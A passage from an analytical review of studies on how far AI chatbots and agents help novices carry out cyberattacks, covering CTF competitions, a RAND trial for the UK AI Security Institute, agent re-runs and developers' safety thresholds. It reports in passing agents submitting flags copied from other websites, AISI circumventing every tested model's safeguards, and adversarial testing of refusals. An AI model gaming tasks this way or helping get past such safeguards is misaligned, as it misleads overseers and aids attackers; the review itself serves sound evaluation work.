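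The briefing's claim that AI helped most on medium-difficulty challenges also depends on ratios. The ratio was 2.4 on the very easy challenges, 3.89 on the medium ones and 2.97 on the hard ones. But on the very easy challenges, 42.6% of AI teams succeeded against 19.1% of human-only teams, a gap of 23.5 percentage points. On the easy ones, the figures were 20.1% and 5.9%, a larger ratio but a smaller gap of 14 points.

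### Did AI help beginners or hinder them?

Journalists and Hack The Box drew different conclusions about weaker teams from the same competition. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that lower-ranked AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reported that lower-ranked teams had the largest advantage from AI.

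Both can be true, because Mitchell's headline is about speed and the other result is about the number of challenges solved. Only teams that solve a challenge have a solving time, so weak teams that solve challenges slowly with an agent can make the AI group look slower even though it solves more challenges.

The published figures on speed also conflict. Hack The Box reports that AI teams were 43% faster among all teams that solved at least one challenge, while Help Net Security describes them as marginally slower on average. This may be because Hack The Box used median times; a few very slow teams would raise a mean without affecting a median.

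Hack The Box calls AI an apparent "competency bridge" that lets people early in their careers solve more, but also a "productivity illusion", because they may lack the skill to check the agent's work. NeuroGrid could not test the second claim, since nobody retested the teams without their agents. Its results also reveal little about career stage, because Hack The Box simply labelled the results for all teams "early career" and those for the top 25% "mid career". A team of experienced professionals with only one free evening could easily have finished near the bottom.

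Hack The Box sells security training, and the briefing recommends that employers invest in it, so the company has a reason to favour the conclusion that AI makes people far more productive with proper training. Its counts may still be right, but the briefing gives 87 out of 120 as 73.3%, when it is 72.5%.

### Teams chose whether to use AI

Teams chose whether to enter with an agent. Because of this self-selection, the AI teams may have been keener or more skilled than the others. Some were specialists. When Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) wanted a strong agent for an experiment, they approached one of the best AI teams from NeuroGrid, which had developed its own agent (*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*).

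Here is an illustrative example in which AI has no effect at all. Suppose committed teams have a 90% chance of solving at least one challenge and casual teams have a 30% chance, with or without an agent. If 27% of human-only teams and 71% of AI teams are committed, the shares that solve at least one challenge are:

Human-only teams: 0.27 × 0.9 + 0.73 × 0.3 = 0.46

AI teams: 0.71 × 0.9 + 0.29 × 0.3 = 0.73

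These are the percentages from NeuroGrid, without any uplift.

The true difference in commitment was probably smaller than this. About 77% of registered AI teams and 72% of human-only teams attempted a challenge, which suggests that the two groups were about equally likely to turn up. Self-selection can also hide uplift if weaker hackers are more likely to bring an agent. Undeclared AI use by "human-only" teams can hide it too, and Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* that rules about AI are hard to enforce online.

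Comparing teams by rank is also flawed because rank reflects how a team did in the competition, not its skill beforehand. If an agent lifts a mediocre team into the top 5%, the team counts as elite. If Hack The Box took its percentiles from a single leaderboard, the teams near the top would all have solved many challenges, with or without AI. The gap between AI and human-only teams would then shrink towards the top even if AI had helped everyone equally. If Hack The Box instead took the top 5% of each group separately, its elite AI group contained only six teams.

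The loops Mitchell describes have a similar explanation. A team whose agent gets stuck falls down the ranking, so the lower ranks will contain many stuck agents however skilled their owners are. NeuroGrid is good evidence that teams with agents could solve many professional-grade challenges in late 2025, but it cannot show how many the same people would have solved without agents.

### Beginners' results over six years

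Researchers can compare beginners from different years without asking who chose to use AI. Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) did this in *Skill or Shortcut?*, using records from picoCTF, an annual competition that Carnegie Mellon University runs mainly for students. Between 20% and 26% of active first-time participants solved at least one hard challenge in 2021, 2023 and 2024, compared with nearly half in 2026. Across all participants, the solve rate on hard challenges rose from 5–7% in earlier years to more than 18% in 2026.

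First-time participants in 2023 and 2024 did about as well as those in 2021, even though ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The jump came in 2026, when capable agents were widely available. Macaulay and colleagues write that competitive players noticed a sudden improvement in AI around the same time, in January and February of that year.

Kearns and colleagues did not observe who used AI, so they considered other explanations for the change in results. Leaked answers usually produce a late burst of solutions from weaker participants, but in 2026 people solved new challenges within minutes of the start. The researchers also argued that a more talented intake would have raised everyone's results, whereas returning participants were less likely than before to improve their position. This argument is weak, because a stronger intake would push returning participants down the ranking. The researchers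 also judged that the challenges were as hard as before, which outsiders can't easily check. AI is still the most likely cause of such a large and sudden change.

Some participants in 2026, not necessarily beginners, were hardly involved in the solving. Several contacted the organisers to contest their disqualification or to ask for fake flags to be removed, and explained that their agents had found the flags on other websites and submitted them as answers. An agent can evidently produce a result, right or wrong, for someone who has no idea where it came from.

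### Beginners working with a chatbot

Tang and colleagues looked more closely at how people use AI under pressure, studying 41 of the 95 players at a 24-hour competition on a university campus, nearly all of them students. The players had 17 new challenges and an assistant that gave them access to several Claude models. The researchers analysed 2,299 messages from 38 of the players, along with surveys and individual scores. The study shows who did well with AI, but it had no comparison group without AI, so it doesn't measure how much AI helped.

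Among players who rated themselves low in both hacking and AI skill, 85% solved one challenge or none. Among those with low hacking skill but high AI skill, 64% earned intermediate or high scores. Tang and colleagues suggest that skill with AI partly made up for a lack of security knowledge.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the researchers measured AI skill by how many security challenges a player had already solved with AI. Everyone in the high-skill group had solved more than five, so they had practised hacking as well as prompting. The second group was also very small. Its percentages are consistent with a group of 11, but other counts in the paper would leave only three people.

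The message logs show more clearly what went wrong for beginners. Players had expected to work through problems with the assistant, but most often they pasted in the whole challenge and asked for a solution. They usually ran whatever it suggested, sending back the output after a median of 23 seconds, and rejected fewer than 1% of its commands. When the AI took a wrong approach, players with little security knowledge followed it further. Some of the weakest teams kept asking the same question in the hope of a better answer, but this worked less often than beginners' other attempts.

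Players with little AI experience also accounted for 91% of the errors caused by the models' safety restrictions, sometimes because they worded a harmless request in a way that sounded malicious. One player with no security experience solved several challenges and finished second among those with no experience by asking the assistant to explain things and using the answers in the next request. This player said afterwards that the hardest part was not knowing what to ask.

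Agents working alone did better than most of these players. The agent from NeuroGrid, running on a model that the players could also use, scored 4,900 points out of 7,700 and would have come second. It ran for about four hours and used less than $100 of computing. Claude Code, a commercially available general programming agent, scored 4,600 and would have come third. Tang and colleagues gave the agents up to three attempts at each challenge and reported Claude Code's score with the best of six sets of instructions, so a beginner might not do as well on the first try. Even so, the players' results suggest that the person often limited the score.

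Expert help could still improve the agent's results. Its developers retried the five challenges it had failed, giving it occasional help, and solved two, which would have been enough to win the competition. On one of these, the agent had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a screen. A person with reverse engineering experience noticed the problem, which a beginner might not have, and told the agent to read the code instead.

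### Competitions in which everyone used AI

*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of using AI in competitions held in North America, the Middle East and North Africa, and India. The 2025 events had 299 participants in 95 teams. In the main event, teams had ten days to attempt 16 challenges and had to submit records of how they solved them.

The 17 teams that directed a model themselves solved an average of 2.7 challenges. The two that used autonomous agents averaged 5.5, and the three that combined the approaches averaged 7.7. Xi and colleagues warn against attributing the differences to the agents, because the groups were small and more experienced teams were probably more likely to choose agents. The averages leave out 16 teams that submitted no valid solution. If most of those teams directed a model themselves, as most of the others did, the average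 for all teams using that approach was lower than 2.7.

Many people handed the problem to the model, as at Tang and colleagues' competition. In 29 of the 48 conversations that Xi and colleagues examined, the model did most of the planning and the person mainly asked for answers. These conversations averaged fewer than two exchanges, compared with about ten when people worked through the problem with the model. A language model classified the conversations, and human reviewers agreed with it on 12 of the 15 they checked. The model may have solved the challenge at once in some short conversations, so a short conversation isn't necessarily a failure.

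A separate event for beginners suggests that instruction can get people past this stage. Over five weeks, 29 beginners in 18 teams watched demonstrations and built their own agents. All 18 teams submitted an agent, and 17 used the simplest design, in which a single agent tries something, reads the result and tries again. The organisers chose five challenges that ChatGPT was known to be able to solve, so the beginners' main achievement was building a working agent.

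### An IT worker learning with an agent

Schachner and Wachter followed only one person, a computer science student with about six years' experience running and engineering IT systems and no hacking experience. Her background is close to that of the engineer an employer might worry about. Over nearly a year, she learned to use an open-source security agent, mostly with Claude models from 2024 and early 2025. She then attempted five challenges from an Austrian national competition, and the researchers compared her results with survey answers from 29 people who had tried the same competition.

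She solved four of the five. For three of these, 89% to 100% of the survey respondents who tried the challenge had also solved it. The fourth was rated hard, and only two of the four respondents who tried it had succeeded. She solved it in 4 hours, against an average of 7.7. On the easiest-rated challenge, she took 7 hours against an average of 1.8, partly because the agent could not use a debugging tool properly and she had to do a calculation by hand. She gave up on the fifth, a cryptography challenge, after 10 hours and 20 attempts.

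The comparison is weak evidence of uplift. Nobody knows how many challenges she would have solved without the agent, and most survey respondents had used AI in their own work. She was also one of the study's two authors, and the thematic analysis relied on her written reflections. She wrote that she had not known "how and where to start", and that the agent helped by suggesting approaches and breaking problems into steps. She felt able to do beginner tasks alone afterwards, but the researchers did not test this.

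She used a lot of trial and error. She made 19 attempts at the challenge that took her 7 hours, while the survey respondents averaged about 4 attempts, and she also made more attempts than average on every other challenge. Failed attempts had no consequences in this practice exercise, but on a company's network each one might alert the security team.

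## RAND's randomised trial for the UK AI Security Institute

In a trial commissioned by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, RAND randomly assigned 157 people to attempt hacking tasks with or without AI. Unlike teams in the competitions, participants did not choose whether to use AI. The trial also had a comparison group without AI, whereas Schachner and Wachter studied one person using an agent and had no similar person working without one. Aguirre and colleagues, who published the results in May 2026, found that nearly everyone failed the harder tasks with or without AI. Novices did better with AI on the easiest task, but the gains in completing whole tasks were generally not statistically significant.

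RAND's trial is the most direct evidence so far on whether AI helps people below expert level carry out an attack from start to finish. AISI has since tested stronger models on a simulated company network, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the testing did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

### Design

The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, with about 78 people in each of two groups. The tasks were three attack chains of different difficulty, each divided into questions. Together, the chains covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Sperisen and colleagues, four of the same researchers, add in a follow-up that participants had eight hours and used the models as chatbots rather than agents.

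The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All were much stronger than the Llama model in Meta's study, but they were not equally strong. Claude Sonnet 3.7 came out about six months before GPT-5. RAND's summary of the trial does not separate the results by model, and an average across them may understate how much the best one helped.

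Participants also had eight times as long as those in Meta's study, and practice could not favour the AI sessions because each person worked under only one condition. But differences in skill between people add more noise in this design, so RAND's trial of 157 people may have been little more precise than a well-balanced crossover trial of 80.

RAND sorted participants into skill tiers and reports results for "novices" and "technical participants". Its summary doesn't define the tiers or give their sizes. Sperisen and colleagues describe the technical participants as fairly advanced users, including some with a cybersecurity background, so a few may have known more about security than an ordinary engineer. The trial was about attackers below expert level, and the summary reports no expert group, so it can't show how close anyone came to an expert's performance.

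How participants are sorted into skill tiers matters because people often misjudge their own hacking skill. *Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies* (2026) warns that self-reports can be unreliable and examines certifications and practical tests as alternatives. Sorting mistakes make the tiers look more alike. Suppose AI raises novices' success rate by 20 percentage points and technical participants' by 4, but a quarter of the people in each tier belong in the other. The measured gains would be 16 and 8 points, so the measured gap between the tiers would be half the real one.

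The summary also does not say what the control group could use instead of AI. Control groups could use the internet in two biology studies, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) and the laboratory trial *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. If RAND's control group could not, the trial did not isolate what AI adds to the web, but it is unclear whether this was the case.

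### Completing a whole attack chain

Aguirre and colleagues report "limited evidence of uplift" in completing the attack chains. This means the evidence for uplift was weak, which is different from evidence that the uplift was small. The difference matters for the easiest chain, but much less for the harder ones.

On the harder chains, nearly all participants failed with or without AI. Uplift can't be larger than the success rate of the people who had AI. For example, if all 78 of them attempted a hard chain and 2 finished, their true success rate could plausibly be as high as 9%, so the uplift could not plausibly be more than 9 points. The summary does not give the real number of finishers, but if it was this low, the trial is good evidence that chatbots from 2025 could not get most non-experts through the harder chains in a day.

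It doesn't follow that AI was useless on those chains, because completion rates leave out partial progress.

The easiest chain leaves much more room for uplift. Its completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. RAND's summary doesn't include confidence intervals for these differences or the completion rates behind them, and an 18-point gain can be strong or weak evidence depending on the completion rate without AI.

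Whether an 18-point gain is statistically significant depends partly on how many novices finished without AI. Suppose there were 39 novices in each group. If 8 finished without AI and 15 with it, the gain would not be significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about minus 2 to plus 38 points. If 1 finished without AI and 8 with it, chance would produce a difference that large only about 3% of the time. Both cases fit the published figure, because Aguirre and colleagues call the estimates "generally" insignificant without saying whether this one was an exception. Sperisen and colleagues later described the trial's uplift as statistically insignificant, without that qualifier.

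### Did novices gain more than technical participants?

Novices had the larger estimated gain in both completion and speed.

| Group | Gain in completing the easiest chain | Speed of finishers with AI ÷ without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 18 points | 2.2 |
| Technical participants | 5 points | 1.4 |

Aguirre and colleagues suggest that this may be skill-levelling, which Basque and colleagues also found in reverse engineering, but again call their evidence limited. It is weaker than the evidence that AI helped novices at all, because the difference between the two gains combines the uncertainty in each.

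As a hypothetical example, if AI raised novices' success rate from 20% to 38% and technical participants' from 50% to 55%, the novices' gain would be 13 percentage points larger. With 39 people in each of the four groups, the 95% confidence interval for that difference would run from about minus 17 to plus 43 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, RAND would have needed about 415 people in each group, or 1,660 in total, which is more than ten times as many as took part.

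Technical participants may also have had less room to improve. If 85% of them could already complete the easiest chain alone, AI could add at most 15 points, less than the novices' 18-point gain. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, so the trial had no chain of medium difficulty on which to compare the tiers fairly. The 5-point gain is therefore weak evidence that AI does little for people with technical skills.

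### Help with getting started

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave them some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would improve performance across all tasks.

Suppose a chain has three questions and, without AI, half of the people who reach each question answer it. Then 50% of people answer at least one question, 25% answer at least two, and 12.5% answer all three.

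- With onboarding uplift alone, 80% answer the first question, but the later questions are as hard as before. The shares become 80%, 40% and 20%.
- With execution uplift, 60% of the people who reach each question answer it. The shares become 60%, 36% and 21.6%.

More people finish the chain in the second case, although the gain on the first question is only 10 points rather than 30. In the first case, the gain shrinks from 30 points to 15 and then to 7.5, even though everyone who passed the first question is as capable as before. Onboarding uplift should produce a shrinking gain in points, so the shrinkage doesn't mean that the AI's help wore off.

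The two kinds of uplift are harder to separate in a real trial. If AI helps weaker participants past the first question, those who reach the second question with AI will be weaker on average than those who reach it without AI. They may then do no better on the second question even if AI is helping each of them. Later questions may also be harder, and participants have less time left for them. AI could therefore have provided some execution uplift that RAND's results don't clearly show.

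Whether onboarding uplift comes from skill or motivation also matters, because a paid volunteer may give up on a frustrating exercise that a criminal would keep working on. If the chatbot mainly kept people from giving up, it would help determined beginners less than if it taught them how to begin. Schachner and Wachter give one example of a chatbot helping a participant who was determined but did not know where to start. RAND's summary does not separate the two explanations.

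*Script Kiddie Uplift* found a similar pattern of partial progress. Script kiddies are unskilled attackers who rely on other people's code. In 101 attempts at eight simple offensive tasks, 38 novices progressed nearly one step further on average when they had code from a model. Beginners can evidently get further with AI without finishing the task, and an attacker might then need a more skilled partner or a better model to complete it.

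### Why the speed figures are unreliable

Among novices who completed a challenge, those with AI were 2.2 times as fast as those without. Technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast. Aguirre and colleagues describe the speed gains as statistically insignificant.

These figures, like the solving times at NeuroGrid, compare only people who finished. Random assignment does not remove the resulting bias, because AI can change who finishes.

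Suppose ten novices work without AI for up to eight hours. Only the two strongest finish, in 3 and 5 hours, an average of 4. Another ten equally skilled novices have AI. It makes the two strongest twice as fast, at 1.5 and 2.5 hours, and allows three weaker people to finish in 5, 6 and 7 hours. The average time among finishers with AI is 4.4 hours, so AI appears to slow people down even though it helped all five.

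One remedy is to count everyone who did not finish as having used the full eight hours. The average is then 7.2 hours without AI and 6.2 with it, which shows the benefit. Another remedy is the log-rank test, which Wan and colleagues used at Meta.

The bias could also make the AI group look faster than it was, if a chatbot's wrong answers stopped some slow but capable people from finishing. On the easiest chain, more people finished with AI than without it, so the larger bias probably came from slow people who finished only because they had AI. If so, the true speed gain for novices was greater than 2.2-fold. But if only about eight novices finished without AI, a couple of unusually quick or slow people could change the ratio considerably, so it would be unwise to rely on the figure.

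### Refusals

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a query. Of those, 40% (about 16 people) needed three or more follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues say this made participants less efficient.

Participants would probably have gained more from an equally capable model that never refused. How much more is unknown, but a simple calculation gives some idea. Suppose the fifth who needed three or more follow-ups got no benefit from AI and everyone else got the full benefit. The novices' gain of 18 points would then have been 22.5 points without refusals (18 ÷ 0.8). If everyone who met a refusal got no benefit, it would have been 36 points (18 ÷ 0.5). The second assumption is surely too extreme, because one refused question in eight hours would rarely make a chatbot useless. Both calculations also assume that novices on the easiest chain met refusals as often as everyone else.

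Randomly giving some participants a version of the same model without safeguards would test this better than comparing participants who met refusals with those who did not. That comparison could mislead because people who get further into an attack have more reason to ask about harmful steps, so they may meet more refusals.

Participants in Meta's study had a weaker model with its refusals removed, and their gain was not significant either. Removing refusals therefore doesn't guarantee a large gain when the model can't do the harder steps, though it probably matters more when the model can do them.

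Refusals seem to have hindered RAND's participants more than *Script Kiddie Uplift* would suggest. That paper tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that they rarely refused requests made one step at a time. The two results are compatible because RAND counted people who met any refusal during a long session. If a model refused 1% of requests at random, someone who sent 70 requests would have about an even chance of at least one refusal.

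How much protection refusals give also depends on the attacker. Computer Weekly reports that AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, although the time its specialists needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours over successive models. A beginner might not manage this alone. The uplift measured in RAND's trial is therefore most relevant to people who use a commercial chatbot with its safeguards in place, and it may understate the uplift for anyone who can get around them.

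### RAND's recommendations

Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI companies avoid enabling new would-be attackers while continuing to develop advanced cyber capabilities. This recommendation fits the finding that novices gained most at the start, because safeguards that stop beginners could matter even if they do little to stop experts. It would be hard to apply, though, since a beginner's first questions about hacking are often the same as a security student's.

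The researchers advise corporate security teams to keep patching known vulnerabilities and to prepare for attackers who persist longer because they have AI. Patching is sensible regardless of the trial's results, but the advice about persistence depends on the idea that AI keeps people motivated, which the trial suggests but does not establish.

They also want researchers to measure "bottleneck" tasks, where a little more help could quickly increase the number of successful attacks. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of success at each of four steps and a 10% chance at a fifth. The chance of completing all five is about 7%. Raising the fifth step to 50% increases that overall chance to 33%, while making the other four steps certain increases it only to 10%. A model that improves at the step where most people fail could therefore suddenly change the results of a trial like this one. Counting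 only successful attacks would give little warning of this, but measuring each step separately might help.

The other recommendations are mostly about gathering better evidence. Aguirre and colleagues want standard benchmarks for uplift, tools for collecting the data, and studies of people working with AI as a normal part of testing a model's cyber capabilities. They recommend that regulators require developers to report how much uplift their models may provide. They also propose a widely accessible database linking misuse of AI with malicious activity, which would help show whether trial results match what happens in real attacks.

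### How worried should people be?

Nearly all participants failed the harder chains, even with eight hours and some of the best chatbots of 2025. The targets also had no active defenders, as Sperisen and colleagues point out, so the same people would probably have done worse against a company that was watching for them. These results are strong evidence against the claim that those chatbots could turn most beginners into capable attackers within a day, but they don't rule out a large gain from AI on the easier attack.

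The reported differences all favour AI. Both tiers completed the easiest chain more often with it, and those who finished did so faster. These results are less convincing together than they first appear, because they come from the same people. If chance had put slightly better novices in the AI group, they would probably have finished both more often and faster. Still, an 18-point gain would be important if it were real. Among 1,000 novices who tried a similar attack, 180 more would succeed, and some could do serious harm with a single success.

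The evidence better supports the cautious reading for difficult attacks and the worried reading for easy ones. Neither is much of a guide to the chatbots of 2026, because a trial like this can go out of date quickly. For example, the biology trial mentioned earlier gave 153 novices laboratory tasks in the summer of 2025, and 5.2% of those with a language model completed the full set, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. One possible explanation was that laboratory work depends on practical skill that nobody can learn from text.

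Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations and found another reason. The models had often given them incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong materials or method, while models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The models' mistakes had therefore caused some of the barrier, and newer models could lower it even if novices were no more skilled. The same may be true of the hacking tasks, since AI agents solved all of RAND's challenges when the researchers tried them again in 2026.

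## RAND's re-run of the same tasks with AI agents

Sperisen and colleagues gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and published the results in June 2026. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, the agent solved every challenge, including the ones that nearly all participants had failed.

Each challenge took less than an hour, and model usage cost less than $20 in total. The researchers wrote plain prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. They supervised the agent only lightly, to get it past programs that had stopped responding.

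Sperisen and colleagues conclude that complex attacks are now accessible to "anyone who can install Claude Code", but their results are better evidence of the agent's abilities than of what a novice could do with it.

### How often did the agent succeed?

RAND does not state in its summary how many times the agent attempted each challenge, how many attempts failed, how often a researcher stepped in, or whether the $20 includes failed attempts. An agent that needed three tries at each challenge could still have "solved every challenge".

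When an agent succeeds in all of n attempts, a rough lower limit for its true success rate is:

lower limit = 0.05^(1/n)

If the agent attempted each of the trial's three attack chains once and solved all three, its true success rate could be as low as 37%, the rate at which three successes in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Ten successes in ten attempts would raise that lower limit to 74%.

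An agent that succeeds 37% of the time could still be very useful to an attacker, because another attempt costs a few dollars and takes little effort. It would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. This holds only if the attacker can keep trying, as on an unmonitored practice machine.

### One model used another's progress

Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. They see this as a risk for companies that only partly clean up after a break-in. A second attacker's agent might find what the first left behind and get in faster, and investigators would have more trouble working out who did what.

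The re-run is also harder to interpret because the target evidently still had traces of the earlier attempt, which gave the second model an easier task than the people in the trial. Suppose the first model completed four steps out of five in 40 minutes and then got stuck, and the second finished the job in 10 minutes. The challenge would count as solved in under an hour, although neither model had solved it alone. RAND doesn't say in its summary whether anything like this happened. If the researchers saw a model build on another's work only once, it makes little difference to the overall result. Restoring the target before each attempt would remove the problem.

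### A newer model and a different way of using it

The trial's participants had to carry out every step themselves and could make a mistake at any of them. Suppose a challenge needs 30 correct actions and nobody can recover from an error. A beginner who gets each action right 95% of the time would finish in 21% of attempts, while an agent that gets each one right 99% of the time would finish in 74%.

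An agent recovers from errors more easily than a beginner using a chatbot. It reads an error message immediately and can try something else within seconds, while a beginner has to notice the error, copy it into the chatbot and make sense of the answer. An agent also doesn't become discouraged, which could matter because Aguirre and colleagues thought some of the chatbots' early benefit came from motivation.

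The models had also improved. Opus 4.6 came out about six months after the newest models in the trial, so RAND changed two things at once and tested only two of the four possible combinations.

| | People follow a chatbot's advice | An agent carries out the steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 models | Nearly everyone failed the harder challenges | No test |
| 2026 models | No test | The agent solved every challenge |

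The 2025 models may already have been able to solve most of the challenges as agents, in which case the trial underestimated what attackers could do with them at the time. Claude Code was already available, and Anthropic disrupted an espionage operation that used it in November 2025, according to ITPro's *These sorts of post-compromise techniques used to be restricted to actors*. Alternatively, the 2026 models might have got most participants through the challenges even as chatbots. RAND could have tested the first possibility without recruiting anyone, by running the trial's Claude models in Claude Code.

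Other tests offer some evidence that better models can make a large difference by themselves. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic initially gave only to selected organisations, succeeded 181 times when the researchers re-ran the experiment. The researchers don't report the number of attempts for Mythos Preview, but the gap is too large to be luck.

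AISI has measured the pace of improvement more generally by estimating the longest security tasks, in human expert time, that models can complete at least 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, it would grow about 2.4 times in six months (2^(6/4.7)). RAND's summary doesn't give the time an expert would need for its harder challenges, so it's unclear whether this growth was enough to bring them within range.

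Evidence also suggests that the way people use a model matters. Claude Code would have come third at the campus competition that Tang and colleagues studied. The players could use Claude models too, so a newer generation of models can't explain the agent's advantage, although the agent had up to three attempts at each challenge.

The software around a model can also affect how well it performs. The consulting firm Booz Allen ranked 18 models by how well they attacked a network, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th. Booz Allen then retested that model with extra attack software. The result was different enough that The Next Web titled its article *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*.

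ITPro reports that Anthropic found no correlation between how dangerous its banned users were and whether they used Claude Code, a chat interface or a direct connection to the model. This is only weak evidence that agents don't matter, because skilled attackers can do a lot through a chat window, and someone with a direct connection can build their own agent.

Like RAND, the security company Forescout switched from chat prompts to agents and tested newer models when it repeated an earlier test of its own, according to Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* All the 2026 models completed two vulnerability research tasks. Half produced a simple working exploit, but only Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 produced a harder one. False positives, where a model reports a flaw that isn't there, were still common.

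Newer models and the switch to agents probably both helped in RAND's re-run, and each may have made the other more useful. An agent that runs commands quickly achieves little if its model keeps choosing the wrong approach, and a model's better advice is of little use to someone who can't carry it out.

### Would a novice have got the same result?

The researchers operated the agent themselves in the re-run, and no novices took part. From running the trial, the researchers knew that each target could be broken into and what real progress looked like, so they could probably tell a hung process from a slow one. This knowledge could affect the result even if they never put it in a prompt.

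Sperisen and colleagues write that users with no security expertise can solve all the challenges in less than an hour if they can install Claude Code. This prediction about people is based on a test of an agent. RAND has tested people alone, people with 2025 chatbots and, more or less, a 2026 agent alone, but it has not tested novices using a 2026 agent, as the claim describes.

A novice with an agent could do worse than the agent alone, because people don't always leave it to work. A beginner might stop the agent during a slow step, send it in the wrong direction or believe it when it wrongly reports success. At Tang and colleagues' competition, the person who worked out why an agent was stuck had reverse engineering experience.

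Refusals could also affect novices more than researchers. Half of the trial's participants with AI had a model refuse a query, while RAND's summary of the re-run doesn't mention refusals. A researcher with a legitimate reason for the work may be able to explain a request more easily than a beginner who doesn't know what the request involves.

Still, the prediction is plausible. The human only had to install a program, ask for something in plain language and occasionally deal with a hung process. An ordinary engineer could do the first two, and most could do the third. Users could also easily check whether they had succeeded by submitting the flag. In Basque and colleagues' study, by contrast, three people believed a model's report of a flaw that didn't exist.

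In a few real cases, people with little hacking skill have directed an agent. The IT worker in Schachner and Wachter's case study solved four of five challenges with older models, though she needed many attempts. Outside the laboratory, an attacker with little apparent skill used agents to break into at least 14 companies, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). These individual cases show that a novice can succeed, but not how often novices who try will do so.

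By contrast, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that people who tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest cyber-capable models in real-world environments found that the models may still need significant human expertise. Both results could be right, because RAND's challenges came with a target, a goal and a clear sign of success, while someone working on a real system has to decide where to look and whether a finding matters.

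A small trial could settle much of this if agents help novices as much as Sperisen and colleagues believe. Suppose 5% of novices can finish a hard challenge with a 2025 chatbot and 50% can with a 2026 agent. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives a required sample of only 12 people per group. The formula is unreliable for groups that small, but 20 per group would be enough, or 40 in total, compared with 157 participants in the original trial.

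They also consider it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched real systems "very soon, if not now". Script kiddies used to need somebody else's attack code even for known flaws, and Claude Code can now write and run it for them. This is a good argument about unpatched systems, but it applies much less to well-maintained ones, at least with the models RAND used. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 had a near-zero success rate at developing exploits by itself in Anthropic's internal tests, and UK AISI found that it completed an average of 16 out of 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network.

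Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can also use AI. A test with only an attacker can't measure the effect of this, but if companies use AI to find and fix flaws faster, the number of successful attacks could rise by less than the re-run suggests, or even fall.

### What AI developers publish about novices

In their safety policies, AI companies treat help for novices as one of the main dangers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compared the cyber thresholds at which its member companies consider extra safeguards and found two common ones. A model crosses the first if it significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second if it can carry out a whole attack without human intervention.

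The companies word these thresholds differently. Amazon's threshold concerns a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive security. Microsoft's highest level includes meaningful uplift to a low-skilled person's ability to find and exploit major vulnerabilities. OpenAI's thresholds describe what the model can do and don't mention the user's skill. The Forum adds that developers must still judge for themselves how much uplift is "significant".

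The Forum describes controlled trials with people as a way to measure uplift, but the nine benchmarks it lists as cited by its members all test models without a human user. One, SWE-bench Verified, measures how well a model fixes ordinary software bugs. A company can therefore define a danger by how much a model helps a novice, but assess it using only tests of the model on its own.

OpenAI's latest assessment relied on similar evidence. In September 2026, the company classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it combined automated benchmarks with expert-led assessments. An outside company, Irregular, also tested the model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on one set, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's post does not mention a trial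 in which novices used Astra. OpenAI may still have run one, and it is unclear whether Anthropic or Google ran one in 2026.

There is a reasonable case for skipping such a trial. A model at OpenAI's Critical level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The user's skill therefore matters less, and waiting months for a human trial could delay safeguards that the company already knows it needs.

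But a trial with novices would also test whether they can get the model to cooperate. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For at least some tests of this kind, OpenAI had other AI models write the prompts and left out the additional filters that protect the public version, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A beginner is probably worse at getting around safeguards than a model built for the purpose, so these figures may understate how well the public version resists novices. But the tests could miss tricks that people discover over weeks of use and share.

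### Anthropic's engineers and Claude Mythos Preview

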